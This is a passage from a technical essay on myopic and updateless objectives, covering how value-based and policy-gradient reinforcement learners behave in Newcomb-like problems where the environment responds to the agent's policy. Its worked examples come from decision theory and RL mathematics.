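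The weights also do not determine which effects of its own output an agent may exploit. If a forecaster cares only about the accuracy of its current forecast, and predicting a bank run would cause one, it can choose whichever prediction is easier to make come true. All its weight is on the current forecast, but it can still gain accuracy by influencing the bank's customers.

### Myopia as a refused improvement

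Under Demski's other definition, which doesn't use weights, an agent is myopic if it refuses some *Pareto improvements*, which are changes that raise at least one of several quantities and lower none. If the quantities are the expected rewards at each time, the repeated Newcomb player is myopic, because it refuses a change of policy that would raise its reward from 5 to 10 in every round.

Demski connects the two definitions by saying that an agent that takes every Pareto improvement must behave as if it had a single set of weights for all its decisions. The standard proof of this kind of result also assumes that the agent can choose at random among whole policies at the outset. Any average of two achievable reward sequences is then achievable too, so the set of achievable sequences is convex and the supporting hyperplane theorem gives the weights.

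Demski still finds this definition unsatisfying. It covers a wide range of behaviour and describes an agent only by what it fails to do. A designer who wants a predictor that cares about one question at a time can specify that goal with weights, but a list of refused improvements does not specify a goal. The definition also suits learners poorly, because a learner must discover its situation before it can see which improvements exist. Demski conjectured that no learning system eventually learns to take every improvement, though he also saw reasons to doubt this.

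Another difficulty is that, in counterfactual mugging, the definition selects paying only if we first average the rewards over the coin, using the probabilities from before the toss. Paying then raises the expected reward from 0 to 4,950, which is a Pareto improvement. If the two sides of the coin count as separate quantities, paying yields −100 on tails and 10,000 on heads, while refusing yields 0 on both, so neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other. Refusing is then Pareto-optimal too, because it is the best policy for anyone who gives tails a probability above about 99 per cent.

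### Three requirements

An updateless objective can now be written as

J(π) = Σ w(i) · E₀[ r_i | π ].

The agent chooses the policy π with the largest J and keeps to it. The formula contains three requirements:

- The weight w(i) of a reward is the same at every decision, apart from a common factor.
- E₀ is an expectation under the agent's prior, before any observation.
- The condition "given π" covers every route by which the policy affects reward, including other agents' predictions of it and reactions to it.

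*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) describes what happens when an agent leaves out some of these routes. Its example is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. To find one, each player compares F(x, y) for different x while keeping y fixed, where y is the strategy the other players respond to. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. According to the post, a player can do better by going straight more often than it would using this calculation, because opponents who know its policy and react to it will swerve more often.

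An invented example shows that each requirement matters. An employer pays the agent 10 at step 0 if it predicts that the agent will do a job at step 1 once paid. Doing the job costs the agent 4. The employer predicts the agent's policy correctly nine times out of ten. An agent that isn't paid has nothing to decide. The discount factor is again 0.9, so the job's cost discounted to step 0 is 3.6.

| What the objective counts | Do the job | Keep the money and leave |
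|---|---|---|
| Everything in the formula | 5.76 | 1 |
| Only reward from step 1 onward | −3.6 | 0 |
| All rewards, but after seeing the payment | 6.4 | 10 |
| All rewards, but with a fixed 50 per cent chance of payment | 3.2 | 5 |

Under the full formula, the agent should do the job. A policy of doing it brings in the payment nine times out of ten, so it is worth 0.9 × (10 − 3.6) = 5.76. A policy of leaving is worth only 1, because the employer rarely pays by mistake.

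If the weights change at step 1, so that only later reward counts, the payment drops out of the objective. This leaves only the negative reward for doing the job, multiplied by the 90 per cent chance of having to do it, so the agent leaves.

Restoring the weight of the earlier reward does not help if the agent updates on having received it, because it then adds the same 10 to both options. Doing the job is worth 6.4 and leaving is worth 10. People who describe updateless objectives as "counting past reward" often miss this. An agent can count all its past reward and still choose as if none of it mattered, because a reward it knows it has received is the same whatever it does next.

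In the last row, the agent uses fixed weights and ignores what it has seen, but assumes that its chance of payment is the same under either policy. Whatever that chance is, leaving scores higher, because doing the job only adds a cost.

These requirements do not settle which weights to use or what belongs in the prior. A weight of 1 on the first reward and 0 on all the others would satisfy them, though it would rarely be useful. The requirements make an agent's decisions agree with the policy it would have chosen beforehand, whether or not that policy is sensible.

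### Reward on a branch that did not happen

The employer's payment arrived earlier in the same episode, so the episode's total return includes it. Total return is not enough in counterfactual mugging, because the agent receives the 10,000 only on the trajectory where the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the agent's trajectory contains either a loss of 100 or no reward, so any positively weighted sum of its rewards still favours refusing.

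The weights therefore have to cover branches as well as times. If P(ω) is the prior probability of a branch ω, a reward at time i on that branch has weight P(ω) · w(i). On tails, the loss of 100 has a weight of one half, and so does the 10,000 on heads. (Where the policy itself affects which branch occurs, as with the employer's payment, P(ω) becomes P(ω | π).)

Updating on an observation changes these weights. When the agent sees tails, the probability of tails rises from one half to one, and the probability of heads falls to zero. Doubling the weight of tails doesn't affect the decision, because it multiplies every remaining reward by the same number. The decision changes because rewards under heads no longer count. Ordinary discounting treats time the same way. Restarting the clock at the current step multiplies the weights of all future rewards by a common factor, which is harmless, but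 it also sets the weights of past rewards to zero.

In a Markov decision process, the swap argument shows that neither zero has any effect. In other settings, the zeros can hurt performance. *Partial Agency* describes an updating agent as one that neglects some of the things it can influence because it already knows how they turned out and cannot imagine them going differently.

### Value functions that include the past

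Some reinforcement learning methods include past reward for unrelated reasons. *From Past to Future* (Gupta, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a *bidirectional value function*, which adds the expected reward-to-go from each state to the discounted reward the agent can expect to have collected on the way there.

Gupta and colleagues aim to predict more quickly how much reward a given policy will receive. A standard prediction method, TD(λ), revises its estimates for earlier states after each new reward, and a number λ between 0 and 1 controls how far back the revisions reach. The method keeps a running average of gradients, which measure how each estimate would change if the model's parameters changed. When the model is a neural network, old gradients go out of date, and a good outcome can lower the estimates for the states that led to it. Gupta and colleagues worked out what an up-to-date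 version of this average would compute, and found that it leads to a combination of past and future return.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on a chain of nine states whose rewards swing between −5 and +5, under a policy that moves left or right at random. Averaged over 100 runs of 50,000 steps, all three versions of their method had lower prediction error than TD(λ) for the same amount of experience. TD(λ) got worse as λ rose from 0, while one version of the new method did best at λ = 0.4. The test was small and covered only prediction, and they leave the choice of actions to future work.

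In an ordinary process, adding past return would not change which action is best. If the robot with the half-charged battery worked on Monday, counting the 4 it earned raises Tuesday's values for working and resting from 2 and 1 to 6 and 5, so the gap is still 1. The paid agent in the employer example likewise adds 10 to both of its options.

A bidirectional value function also weights past rewards differently from an updateless objective. It multiplies a reward from k steps ago by (λγ)^k, so older rewards count for less. An updateless objective keeps its weights fixed, which means that older rewards count for more than the present one, by a factor of 1/γ^k. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a reward from two steps ago has 0.81 times the weight of the present reward in the bidirectional value and 1.23 times its weight in the updateless objective.

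### When past reward changes the best action

For some objectives, the reward collected so far affects what the agent should do next, even though nobody predicts its policy. One example is *conditional value at risk*, the average return over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst half. Investors and engineers use it to guard against bad outcomes.

Suppose that an agent first receives 0 or 10 at random, with equal probability. It then chooses between a safe 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 12 with equal probability. To maximise expected return, it should always gamble, because the gamble pays 6 on average. The average of the worst half of returns gives a different ranking (the example and its figures are invented for illustration):

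| After receiving 0 | After receiving 10 | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 4 |
| Safe | Gamble | 4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 5 |
| Gamble | Safe | 6 |

The best policy is to gamble after a first reward of 0 and play safe after a first reward of 10, although the options are the same both times. An agent that could not remember its first reward could not follow this policy.

An agent that re-plans can also fail to carry out this policy. If it has received 0 and considers the worst half of outcomes from that point on, the safe option yields 4 and the gamble yields 0, so it plays safe. It also plays safe after receiving 10, so its worst-half average is 4 instead of 6. The environment is ordinary, but the plan and the later choice conflict because an average over the worst half of outcomes is not an expected sum of rewards, the kind of objective that Bellman's principle assumes.

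A change in the bookkeeping removes the conflict. For a total return R, the average over the worst share α of outcomes equals the largest value, over all numbers c, of

c − E[ max(0, c − R) ] / α.

The expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of c. For the best policy in the example, c = 12 gives the maximum. With c fixed at 12, an agent that has received 0 will fall short by 8 if it plays safe and by 6 on average if it gambles, so it gambles. An agent that has received 10 will not fall short if it plays safe and will fall short by 1 on average if it gambles, so it plays safe. Each action can again be judged separately, provided the agent knows its accumulated reward and keeps the threshold c that was best for the whole episode.

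With c fixed, this is the expected value of a function of the rewards. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, show how to turn any such objective into an ordinary Markov decision process. They add a record of past rewards to the state and replace each reward with the change it makes to the objective. The new rewards add up to the original objective, so every policy has the same expected value in both versions, and standard learning methods apply.

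The record can often be short. If the objective is the largest reward in an episode, the agent only has to remember the largest so far. Nägele and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft with a penalty for its top speed. Once the craft has reached some speed, flying that fast again adds no penalty, so the agent has to track its top speed so far. This agent found better compromises between landing well and keeping its top speed low than one penalised for its speed at every step. In a second experiment, on investment, their agent was clearly ahead on the years it had trained on, but not on later ones.

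Remembering more of the past solves these problems because the agent's history contains everything that affects the best action. It does not solve counterfactual mugging, where the agent already remembers everything.

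## Why do learners that value actions miss the best policy?

Most reinforcement learners do not know the rules of their environment, so they have to estimate each action's value from the rewards they receive. If the environment responds to the policy, those rewards also depend on the policy the learner was following when it collected them. A learner that ignores this can settle on the wrong behaviour even when all its estimates are accurate.

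### How a learner estimates action values

The best-known method, *Q-learning*, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

The part in brackets comes from Bellman's formula, with estimates in place of true values. The *learning rate* α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves.

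Suppose the robot with the half-charged battery estimates the value of charging on Monday as 5, but the true value is 9. Its values for Tuesday are already correct. It charges, earns nothing, and starts Tuesday with a full battery, which makes its best action that day worth 10. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4. After enough Mondays, the estimate will be close to 9.

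A variant called *SARSA* replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the learner takes next. If the robot tries resting on Tuesday, which is worth 1, the estimate for charging falls to 4.59. *Expected SARSA* averages the estimates over the actions the policy might take next. A problem with a single choice has no next action, so the three methods are the same.

A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another is better, so it also has to explore. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε (epsilon) and otherwise picks another at random. A *softmax* learner gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimate and β (beta) is the *temperature*. With estimates of 9 and 8, it takes the better action 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and more than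 99.99 per cent of the time at temperature 0.1. Designers usually lower ε or β gradually, so that the learner takes the best-looking action more and more often but never quite stops trying the others.

### A learner in Newcomb's problem

Suppose an ε-greedy learner plays Newcomb's problem many times. The opaque box contains 10 when full, and the transparent box contains 5. The predictor knows the learner's current probabilities but not which action it will draw. The learner starts by choosing at random, then explores less and less. The table gives the average rewards, calculated from the published payoffs.

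| Chance of one-boxing | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.05 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in every row, so the learner starts to favour it. The predictor then fills the box less often, which lowers the average reward for both actions equally. The learner ends up taking both boxes and earning about 5 a round, down from 7.5 when it chose at random.

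The learner's estimates are all correct. Once the predictor expects two-boxing, one-boxing earns almost nothing. But the learner has no estimate of what it would earn if it always one-boxed and the predictor knew this.

### What such a learner can converge to

Bell and colleagues prove a general result about learners of this kind. Their theorem has two conditions:

- The learner becomes greedy, meaning that the probability of its taking an action with the highest estimate approaches 1.
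- Its estimates become accurate, meaning that if its policy settles down, the estimates approach the true action values under that policy.

If such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, at least in the states that the learner keeps visiting. This is because if the learner settled on a policy that used an inferior action, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and a greedy learner would then drop the action.

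Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the second condition if they store their values in a table, use suitable learning rates and never stop exploring, provided the environment is *continuous*, meaning that a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the rewards and transitions. The theorem also covers neural networks if their estimates converge to the true values. Continuity is often a reasonable assumption, because even someone with the agent's source code may have to estimate its action probabilities by running it many times, and such estimates change smoothly with the policy.

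Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one ratifiable policy, but a discontinuous one may have none. In an invented variant of Death in Damascus, Death goes to Damascus if the agent's probability of staying there is at least one half, and to Aleppo otherwise. Fleeing to Aleppo is better if that probability is at least one half, and staying is better if it is lower, so no policy uses only the actions that are best under it.

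A ratifiable policy may not be a good one. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Other problems have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent that uses the same policy, and each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. The ratifiable policies are to always choose A, to always choose B, and to choose A a third of the time, which earns only 2/3 on average. A learner that starts out choosing A less than a third of the time will get more reward from B, and may settle on always choosing B, which earns half as much as always choosing A.

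All this assumes that the learner keeps exploring. If it stops, its estimates need only be accurate for the actions it still takes, and Bell and colleagues show that the policy it converges to then only has to be *weakly ratifiable*. This means that all the actions the policy takes have the same action value, whatever the other actions are worth. The main theorem requires *strong ratifiability*, which adds that no unused action may have a higher value. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one action in each state. One-boxing is therefore weakly ratifiable, though it is not strongly ratifiable. A learner that happens to one-box and stops exploring early can keep one-boxing forever, but one that never stops exploring cannot settle on it.

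Some optimal policies fail even the weaker test. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where p is the policy's probability of taking the first. The first action earns 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² and the second earns −100(p − 1/2)². The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.5 on average. But for any p, the first action earns 1 more than the second, so a learner that keeps exploring can converge only to taking the first action every time, which earns −24. Both averages are calculated from the formulas.

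### Learners that never settle

The theorem limits which policies a learner can converge to, but the learner may not converge at all. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin between staying and fleeing. An ε-greedy learner with a small ε never does this, because it always strongly favours one city. If it favours Damascus, Death waits there, so fleeing looks better and the learner switches to Aleppo, where Death follows. As long as the learner keeps exploring, it cannot converge to any policy.

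Over a long run, the learner might still spend half its time in each city, as the best policy does. Its reward would still be low, because Death knows its policy at each moment. With ε = 0.01, a learner that keeps changing its favourite city earns about 0.2 a round, while one that chooses by coin toss earns 5 (calculated from the payoffs).

A softmax learner can choose between two actions with equal probability, since it does so whenever its estimates for them are equal. Bell and colleagues tested whether it finds the right mixture in an asymmetric version of the problem, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy there is to flee with probability 2/3, which is also the only ratifiable policy. They set the temperature after n rounds to n^(−k), so a larger k means faster cooling. They made 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each value of k in steps of 0.025, and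 510,000 runs for each value between 0.5 and 0.55 in steps of 0.005. They counted a run as converged if its final estimate for fleeing was at least 5.5. This threshold separates learners that found the mixture, for which fleeing is worth 6.67, from those stuck on always fleeing, for which it is worth 5.

The learner converged reliably when its temperature β fell slowly enough. In the experiments, the share of successful runs repeatedly had a kink at k = 0.5. One plausible reason is that the random error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5). If the temperature falls faster than the errors do, chance differences between the estimates can decide the policy. To flee with probability 2/3, the learner needs its estimate for fleeing to exceed the other estimate by β × ln 2. After 5,000 rounds, this gap is 0.054 if k = 0.3 but only 0.010 if k = 0.5.

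Lowering the temperature slowly does not always make a learner converge. In Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem, there are three actions, and the only ratifiable policy is to take each a third of the time. Each action earns an amount equal to the probability of the next action in a cycle, plus a bonus that grows with its own probability. The bonus applies only while all three probabilities are above 1/4. Near the even mixture, the bonus favours whichever action is slightly more likely. With probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, the actions earn about 2.03, 1.84 and 1.88 (calculated from the published formula), so the learner moves further from the even mixture. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges in this problem, if it explores endlessly and uses the same learning rate for all actions.

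In *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a slowly cooling softmax learner does not converge in this game. They support this with five simulated runs in which the temperature was 1/log t after t rounds. They also believe that for an ε-greedy learner even the long-run share of each move fails to converge. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the learner kept changing its favourite move, and it kept each favourite for longer than the one before. Its estimates were averages of all past rewards, so the longer it had played, the more new evidence it took to change them.

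Failing to converge is an advantage in this game. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns −3 on average, and no policy earns less. A player who always chooses rock only ever draws and so earns 0, which is the most any policy can earn. An ε-greedy learner that keeps changing its favourite move earns about −0.09 a round at ε = 0.01. (These averages are calculated from the payoffs.)

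Learning in ordinary games shows a similar pattern. In *fictitious play*, each player responds as well as possible to the moves the others have made so far. Bell and colleagues note that it can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and that it always converges in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss but can cycle forever in other games.

### How often each action is taken

Even when a policy never converges, the share of rounds in which the learner takes each action may converge. Bell and colleagues prove several constraints on these shares for learners that are almost deterministic, such as an ε-greedy learner whose ε shrinks to zero. The results cover only problems with one state, in which each choice affects only the current reward. If several actions keep a positive share, they must all earn the same reward when the learner favours them. While the learner favours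 one of these actions, some other action must also look at least as good, since otherwise the learner would never stop favouring it.

In Newcomb's problem, this rules out a lasting mix of one-boxing and two-boxing, because settling on one-boxing earns 10 and settling on two-boxing earns 5. But another result allows the learner to one-box in almost every round without its policy ever converging.

For example, suppose a learner with ε fixed at 0.1 starts out favouring one-boxing, which earns 9 on average. Two-boxing earns 14 when the learner tries it, so the learner soon switches. The predictor responds, and two-boxing now earns only 6. The learner's estimate for two-boxing soon falls below 9, often before the learner has tried one-boxing again and found that it now earns less too, so the learner switches back.

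With average rewards and a small learning rate, this learner favours one-boxing about 83 per cent of the time and earns about 8.8 a round. A learner with the same ε that has settled on two-boxing earns 5.5. The first learner does better because its estimate for one-boxing is out of date and still reflects what one-boxing earned when the predictor expected it. These figures are calculated from the published payoffs and are not published results. With random rewards, an unlucky streak can leave the first learner two-boxing for a very long time.

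### What exploration reveals about a predictor

Some learners do learn to one-box by valuing actions. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) trained an ε-greedy SARSA learner on a version of Newcomb's problem about two leaking oil wells. An underwater robot decides whether to repair one of them, and its partner's choice matches its own with a fixed probability. The robot loses 2,000 if both repair, 4,000 if it repairs alone, 1,000 if only the partner repairs and 3,000 if neither does. Skipping the repair reduces the robot's loss by 1,000 whatever the partner does, just as taking both boxes always adds 5.

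Over 50 runs of 10,000 steps, the learner learned to repair when the probability of a match was well above 0.75 and to skip the repair when it was well below. At 0.75, where the two actions have equal average rewards, the learner chose more or less at random.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the match in this experiment is with the action the learner actually takes, including its exploratory ones. Compare two predictors facing an agent that one-boxes 90 per cent of the time, again with boxes worth 10 and 5:

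| What the predictor knows | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself, with 90 per cent accuracy | 9 | 6 |
| The policy, but not the random draw | 9 | 14 |

When the agent takes one box, the two predictors look the same. They differ only when it explores. The first usually foresees the exploratory choice and leaves the opaque box empty, so the learner finds out that two-boxing is costly. The second has usually filled the box in the expectation of one-boxing, so exploration makes two-boxing look profitable. (In his 2019 discussion of repeated Newcomb problems, Demski writes at one point that exploration tends to teach one-boxing when the predictor knows no more than the agent does. His argument as a whole, however, supports two-boxing.)

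*Predictable Exploration*, a related post, makes the general point that random exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, while the reward in Newcomb's problem comes from taking it predictably. The agent could instead explore in a way that others can foresee, but this creates two problems. If the agent can also foresee its own exploration, it knows which action it will take and may have no sound basis for judging the alternatives. Other agents can also exploit its predictability. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. If an agent predictably cooperates for a round, the other player will probably defect, and the agent will learn to defect too.

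The post therefore suggests exploring predictably among policies. Under one candidate policy, the agent cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other player. An opponent who can see this policy has a reason to cooperate, so the agent can learn that the policy works well. But a shrewd opponent might refuse to cooperate until the agent offers better terms.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores policies. For each candidate policy, the agent computes what it would earn in the worst case its beliefs allow, then picks the policy that would earn the most. They tested it on Newcomb's problem, with 10 in the opaque box when full and 1 in the transparent box, and varied how accurately the predictor reads the agent's policy. The agent one-boxed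 when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, which is the best policy in each case. They report that the same approach finds the best policies in the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

A learner of action values would fare worse with this predictor. Two-boxing earns 1 more than one-boxing under any given policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to two-box, whatever the predictor's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.9 this earns 2 a round, while one-boxing earns 9 (calculated from the published payoffs). The comparison is not entirely fair, because the agent built by Aryal and colleagues had the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn in this test. The result shows that scoring policies gives the right answer once the agent knows how the environment responds, but not how an agent could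 learn this from experience.

### Why build on action values at all?

Bell and colleagues still expect practical methods for policy-dependent environments to grow out of learners that value actions, partly because these learners are well developed, while a general method for such environments would have to start from scratch. They also point out that action values sometimes lead to the best policy. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's policy, some of these learners find the optimal policy of playing each move with equal probability.

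Their other reason is that most real environments respond only partly to the policy. Most of what happens around a self-driving car depends on what the car does, whatever other drivers believe about it. A weak response may not change which policy is best. If a full opaque box held 4 instead of 10, two-boxing would earn 5 and one-boxing 4, so a learner that ends up two-boxing would be right. But the response has to be weak compared with what is at stake in the choice, and a learner that only estimates action values cannot check this. Bell and colleagues therefore suggest extending these methods to detect when the environment responds to the policy and correct for it.

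## Do policy-gradient methods optimise the whole policy?

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, without choosing actions by their estimated values. They estimate how a small change to the policy would affect an episode's expected return, then move the policy in the direction that raises that return. The expected return is an average over every branch the episode might take, before the agent has observed anything, so the goal is the updateless objective J(π), with whatever weights the return gives to each reward. But the usual gradient estimate counts only the policy's effects through the agent's actions.

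### From expected return to a learning rule

The basic method, REINFORCE, comes from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. Suppose the policy depends on adjustable numbers θ (theta), such as the weights of a neural network, and gives action a in state s the probability π_θ(a | s). A trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, and R(τ) is its return. The expected return is

J(θ) = Σ P(τ | θ) · R(τ),

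summed over all possible trajectories. The *gradient* ∇J is the list of slopes of J, one for each number in θ. Nobody can sum over every trajectory in a realistic task, but calculus supplies a way round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = E[ R(τ) · ∇log P(τ | θ) ].

This is an average over trajectories that the agent actually generates, so a learner can estimate it from a sample of episodes.

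The probability of a trajectory is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the starting state and the transitions do not depend on θ, their gradients are zero, which leaves

∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where the sum runs over the steps t of the episode. The quantity ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the *score* of an action, and moving θ in its direction makes that action more likely. REINFORCE runs some episodes, multiplies the scores in each by the return, averages the results and takes a small step in that direction.

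Textbooks state the assumption about the environment explicitly. *Part 3* of OpenAI's online course on reinforcement learning lists it as a separate step of the derivation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats everything except the policy as constant. The assumption also makes the method practical. As *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the gradient formula contains no term for the environment's transition rule or its derivative, so the learner does not need to know that rule.

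When there is a single choice between two actions and p is the probability of the first, the first action's score is 1/p and the second's is −1/(1 − p). The average estimate is the average return after the first action minus the average return after the second. For the robot with the half-charged battery, charging on Monday leads to a return of 9 and working leads to 5.8, so the estimate averages 3.2. This is the true slope, because the expected return is 5.8 + 3.2p, where p is the probability of charging.

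### Why past reward drops out

REINFORCE as written multiplies every score by the whole return, including reward received before the action. Nearly everyone replaces the return with the reward-to-go, on the grounds that an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

The justification is that scores average to zero. With two actions, the average score is p · 1/p − (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 0. If an earlier reward is already fixed when the agent draws its action, multiplying the score by that reward still gives an average of zero. Siboni's *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (2026) shows that the same result follows without relying on terms cancelling. Each reward depends only on the trajectory up to that point, so differentiating the rewards one at a time never pairs a reward with a later action.

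Removing past reward makes the estimates less noisy. Suppose the robot worked on Monday and earned 4, and on Tuesday it works (earning 2) or rests (earning 1) with equal probability. Using Tuesday's reward alone, the estimate of the slope is either 4 or −2. With Monday's 4 included, it is either 12 or −10. Both average 1, but the variance rises from 9 to 121. Subtracting a *baseline*, a number that does not depend on the action, can reduce the noise further. With Tuesday's average reward of 1.5 as the baseline, both estimates are exactly 1.

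In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, Han, Ren and colleagues (2021) used the same fact for tasks where rewards arrive only every few steps and may depend on everything the agent has done since the last reward. They split the action value into one part for the history and one for the current step. Only the current-step part affects the policy gradient, and the split reduced the gradient's variance in their robot-control tests.

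The Stanford notes *Policy Gradients* discount each later reward from the moment of the action. To match a return discounted from the start of the episode, the term for step t needs an extra factor γ^t. Leaving it out matters when one entry of the policy covers several steps. In an invented example, an agent cannot tell step 0 from step 1, and action A earns 1 more than B at step 0 but 1.05 less at step 1. With γ = 0.9, the true slope of the discounted return in the probability of A is 1 − 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.055. Without the factor, the slope is calculated as 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, which pushes the agent toward B.

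Replacing return with reward-to-go relies on two assumptions. The environment must not depend on θ, and, given what the agent has observed, earlier rewards must carry no information about which action it draws next. OpenAI's *Extra Material* uses the second assumption when it takes the probability of the action, given the earlier reward, directly from the policy. A predictor can break either assumption.

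### The part of the gradient that REINFORCE misses

If the environment responds to the policy, the gradient must include the terms that the derivation set to zero. In the notation F(x, y), where the agent acts by x and the environment responds to y, the slope of F(θ, θ) has two parts. One comes from changing x with y fixed, and the other, called the response term, comes from changing y with x fixed.

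Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work, but the gradient can be calculated from their payoffs for Newcomb's problem. The expected return is 5 + 5p, where p is the probability of taking one box, so the true slope is 5. The return can also be written as 5 − 5x + 10y, where x is the agent's probability of taking one box and y is the same probability as it affects the predictor. The slope is therefore the sum of −5 from the action and +10 from the predictor's response. The REINFORCE estimate averages −5 because it compares the two actions under the current policy, where two-boxing always earns 5 more.

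The average estimate has the wrong sign, so more data cannot correct it. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as is common for a choice between two actions. At p = 0.5, the true slope in θ is +1.25, but the average estimate is −1.25. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers p to about 0.469 and the expected return from 7.5 to 7.34. Further updates move the agent toward two-boxing, which earns it 5.

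A policy that starts close to one-boxing can take a long time to leave it, because its slope in θ is multiplied by p(1 − p). At the same learning rate, the average updates need about 220 steps to bring p from 0.99 down to 0.5, and about 2,000 steps from 0.999. A developer who stopped training early might conclude that the policy was stable. In a problem with one state, the average update is zero exactly when the policy is weakly ratifiable. Always one-boxing is, but any remaining probability of two-boxing grows. (These figures and the link to ratifiability are calculations, not published results.)

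*Partial Agency* borrows the term "stop-gradient" from neural-network programming for this kind of optimisation, in which the gradient passes through the first argument of F but not the second. Programmers don't need to add the stop-gradient to REINFORCE, because the derivation already contains it. The average return can still reveal the problem. OpenAI advises watching it rather than the "loss" that the program minimises, because the loss does not measure performance. If the average return keeps falling even with small steps and large samples, one possible cause is that the environment is responding to the policy. Some methods do estimate the response term, for instance in performative reinforcement learning (see *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

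### Three kinds of predictor

Whether past reward helps depends on how the predictor gets its information. Suppose the training log records the money in the opaque box as a reward before the agent chooses, even though the agent sees it only afterwards. The log records the 5 from the transparent box as a reward after the choice. The true slope is 5 in every row of the table, and the last two columns give the average estimates. All the figures are calculated from Bell and colleagues' payoffs.

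| What the predictor does | True slope | Using the full return | Using reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the action the agent will draw | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Reads only the action probabilities | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Runs the policy once, and the log includes that run | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Runs the policy once, but the log omits that run | 5 | −5 | −5 |

A predictor can foresee the draw if, for example, it knows the seed of the agent's random-number generator. The box is then full exactly when the agent takes one box. In the full return, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5, which gives the correct slope of 5. Reward-to-go leaves out the 10 because it was recorded before the choice, so it compares 0 with 5 and gives a slope of −5. The error comes from the order of the log, so recording the payment after the choice would also correct it. If the predictor foresees the draw only 90 per cent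 of the time, the true slope is 9 − 6 = 3. The full return still gives the correct slope, and reward-to-go still gives −5.

When the predictor reads only the probabilities, the contents of the box are independent of which action is drawn. Counting the payment adds an average of 10p to the return from each action, so the difference between them doesn't change. But it makes the estimate noisier. At p = 0.5, the variance is 25 with reward-to-go and 325 with the full return.

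A predictor that runs the policy once and copies the result fills the box with probability p as well. If the log treats the simulated run as one of the agent's own actions, the return depends on two draws from the same policy. Crediting both with the full return gives these estimates at p = 0.5, where each score is +2 for one-boxing and −2 for two-boxing:

| Simulated run | Real run | Return | Sum of scores | Estimate |
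|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| One box | Both | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | One box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Both | 5 | −4 | −20 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the average is 5. The simulated run contributes +10 and the real run −5. Reward-to-go also works here, because the payment comes after the simulated run in the log. If the simulated run were in a separate episode with no reward, the +10 would disappear.

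The agent must also receive the same input in the simulation and the real choice. If it can tell them apart, its policy has a separate entry for each, and REINFORCE will train it to take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, for a return of 15. That is the best policy in such an environment, but the predictor no longer predicts the real choice.

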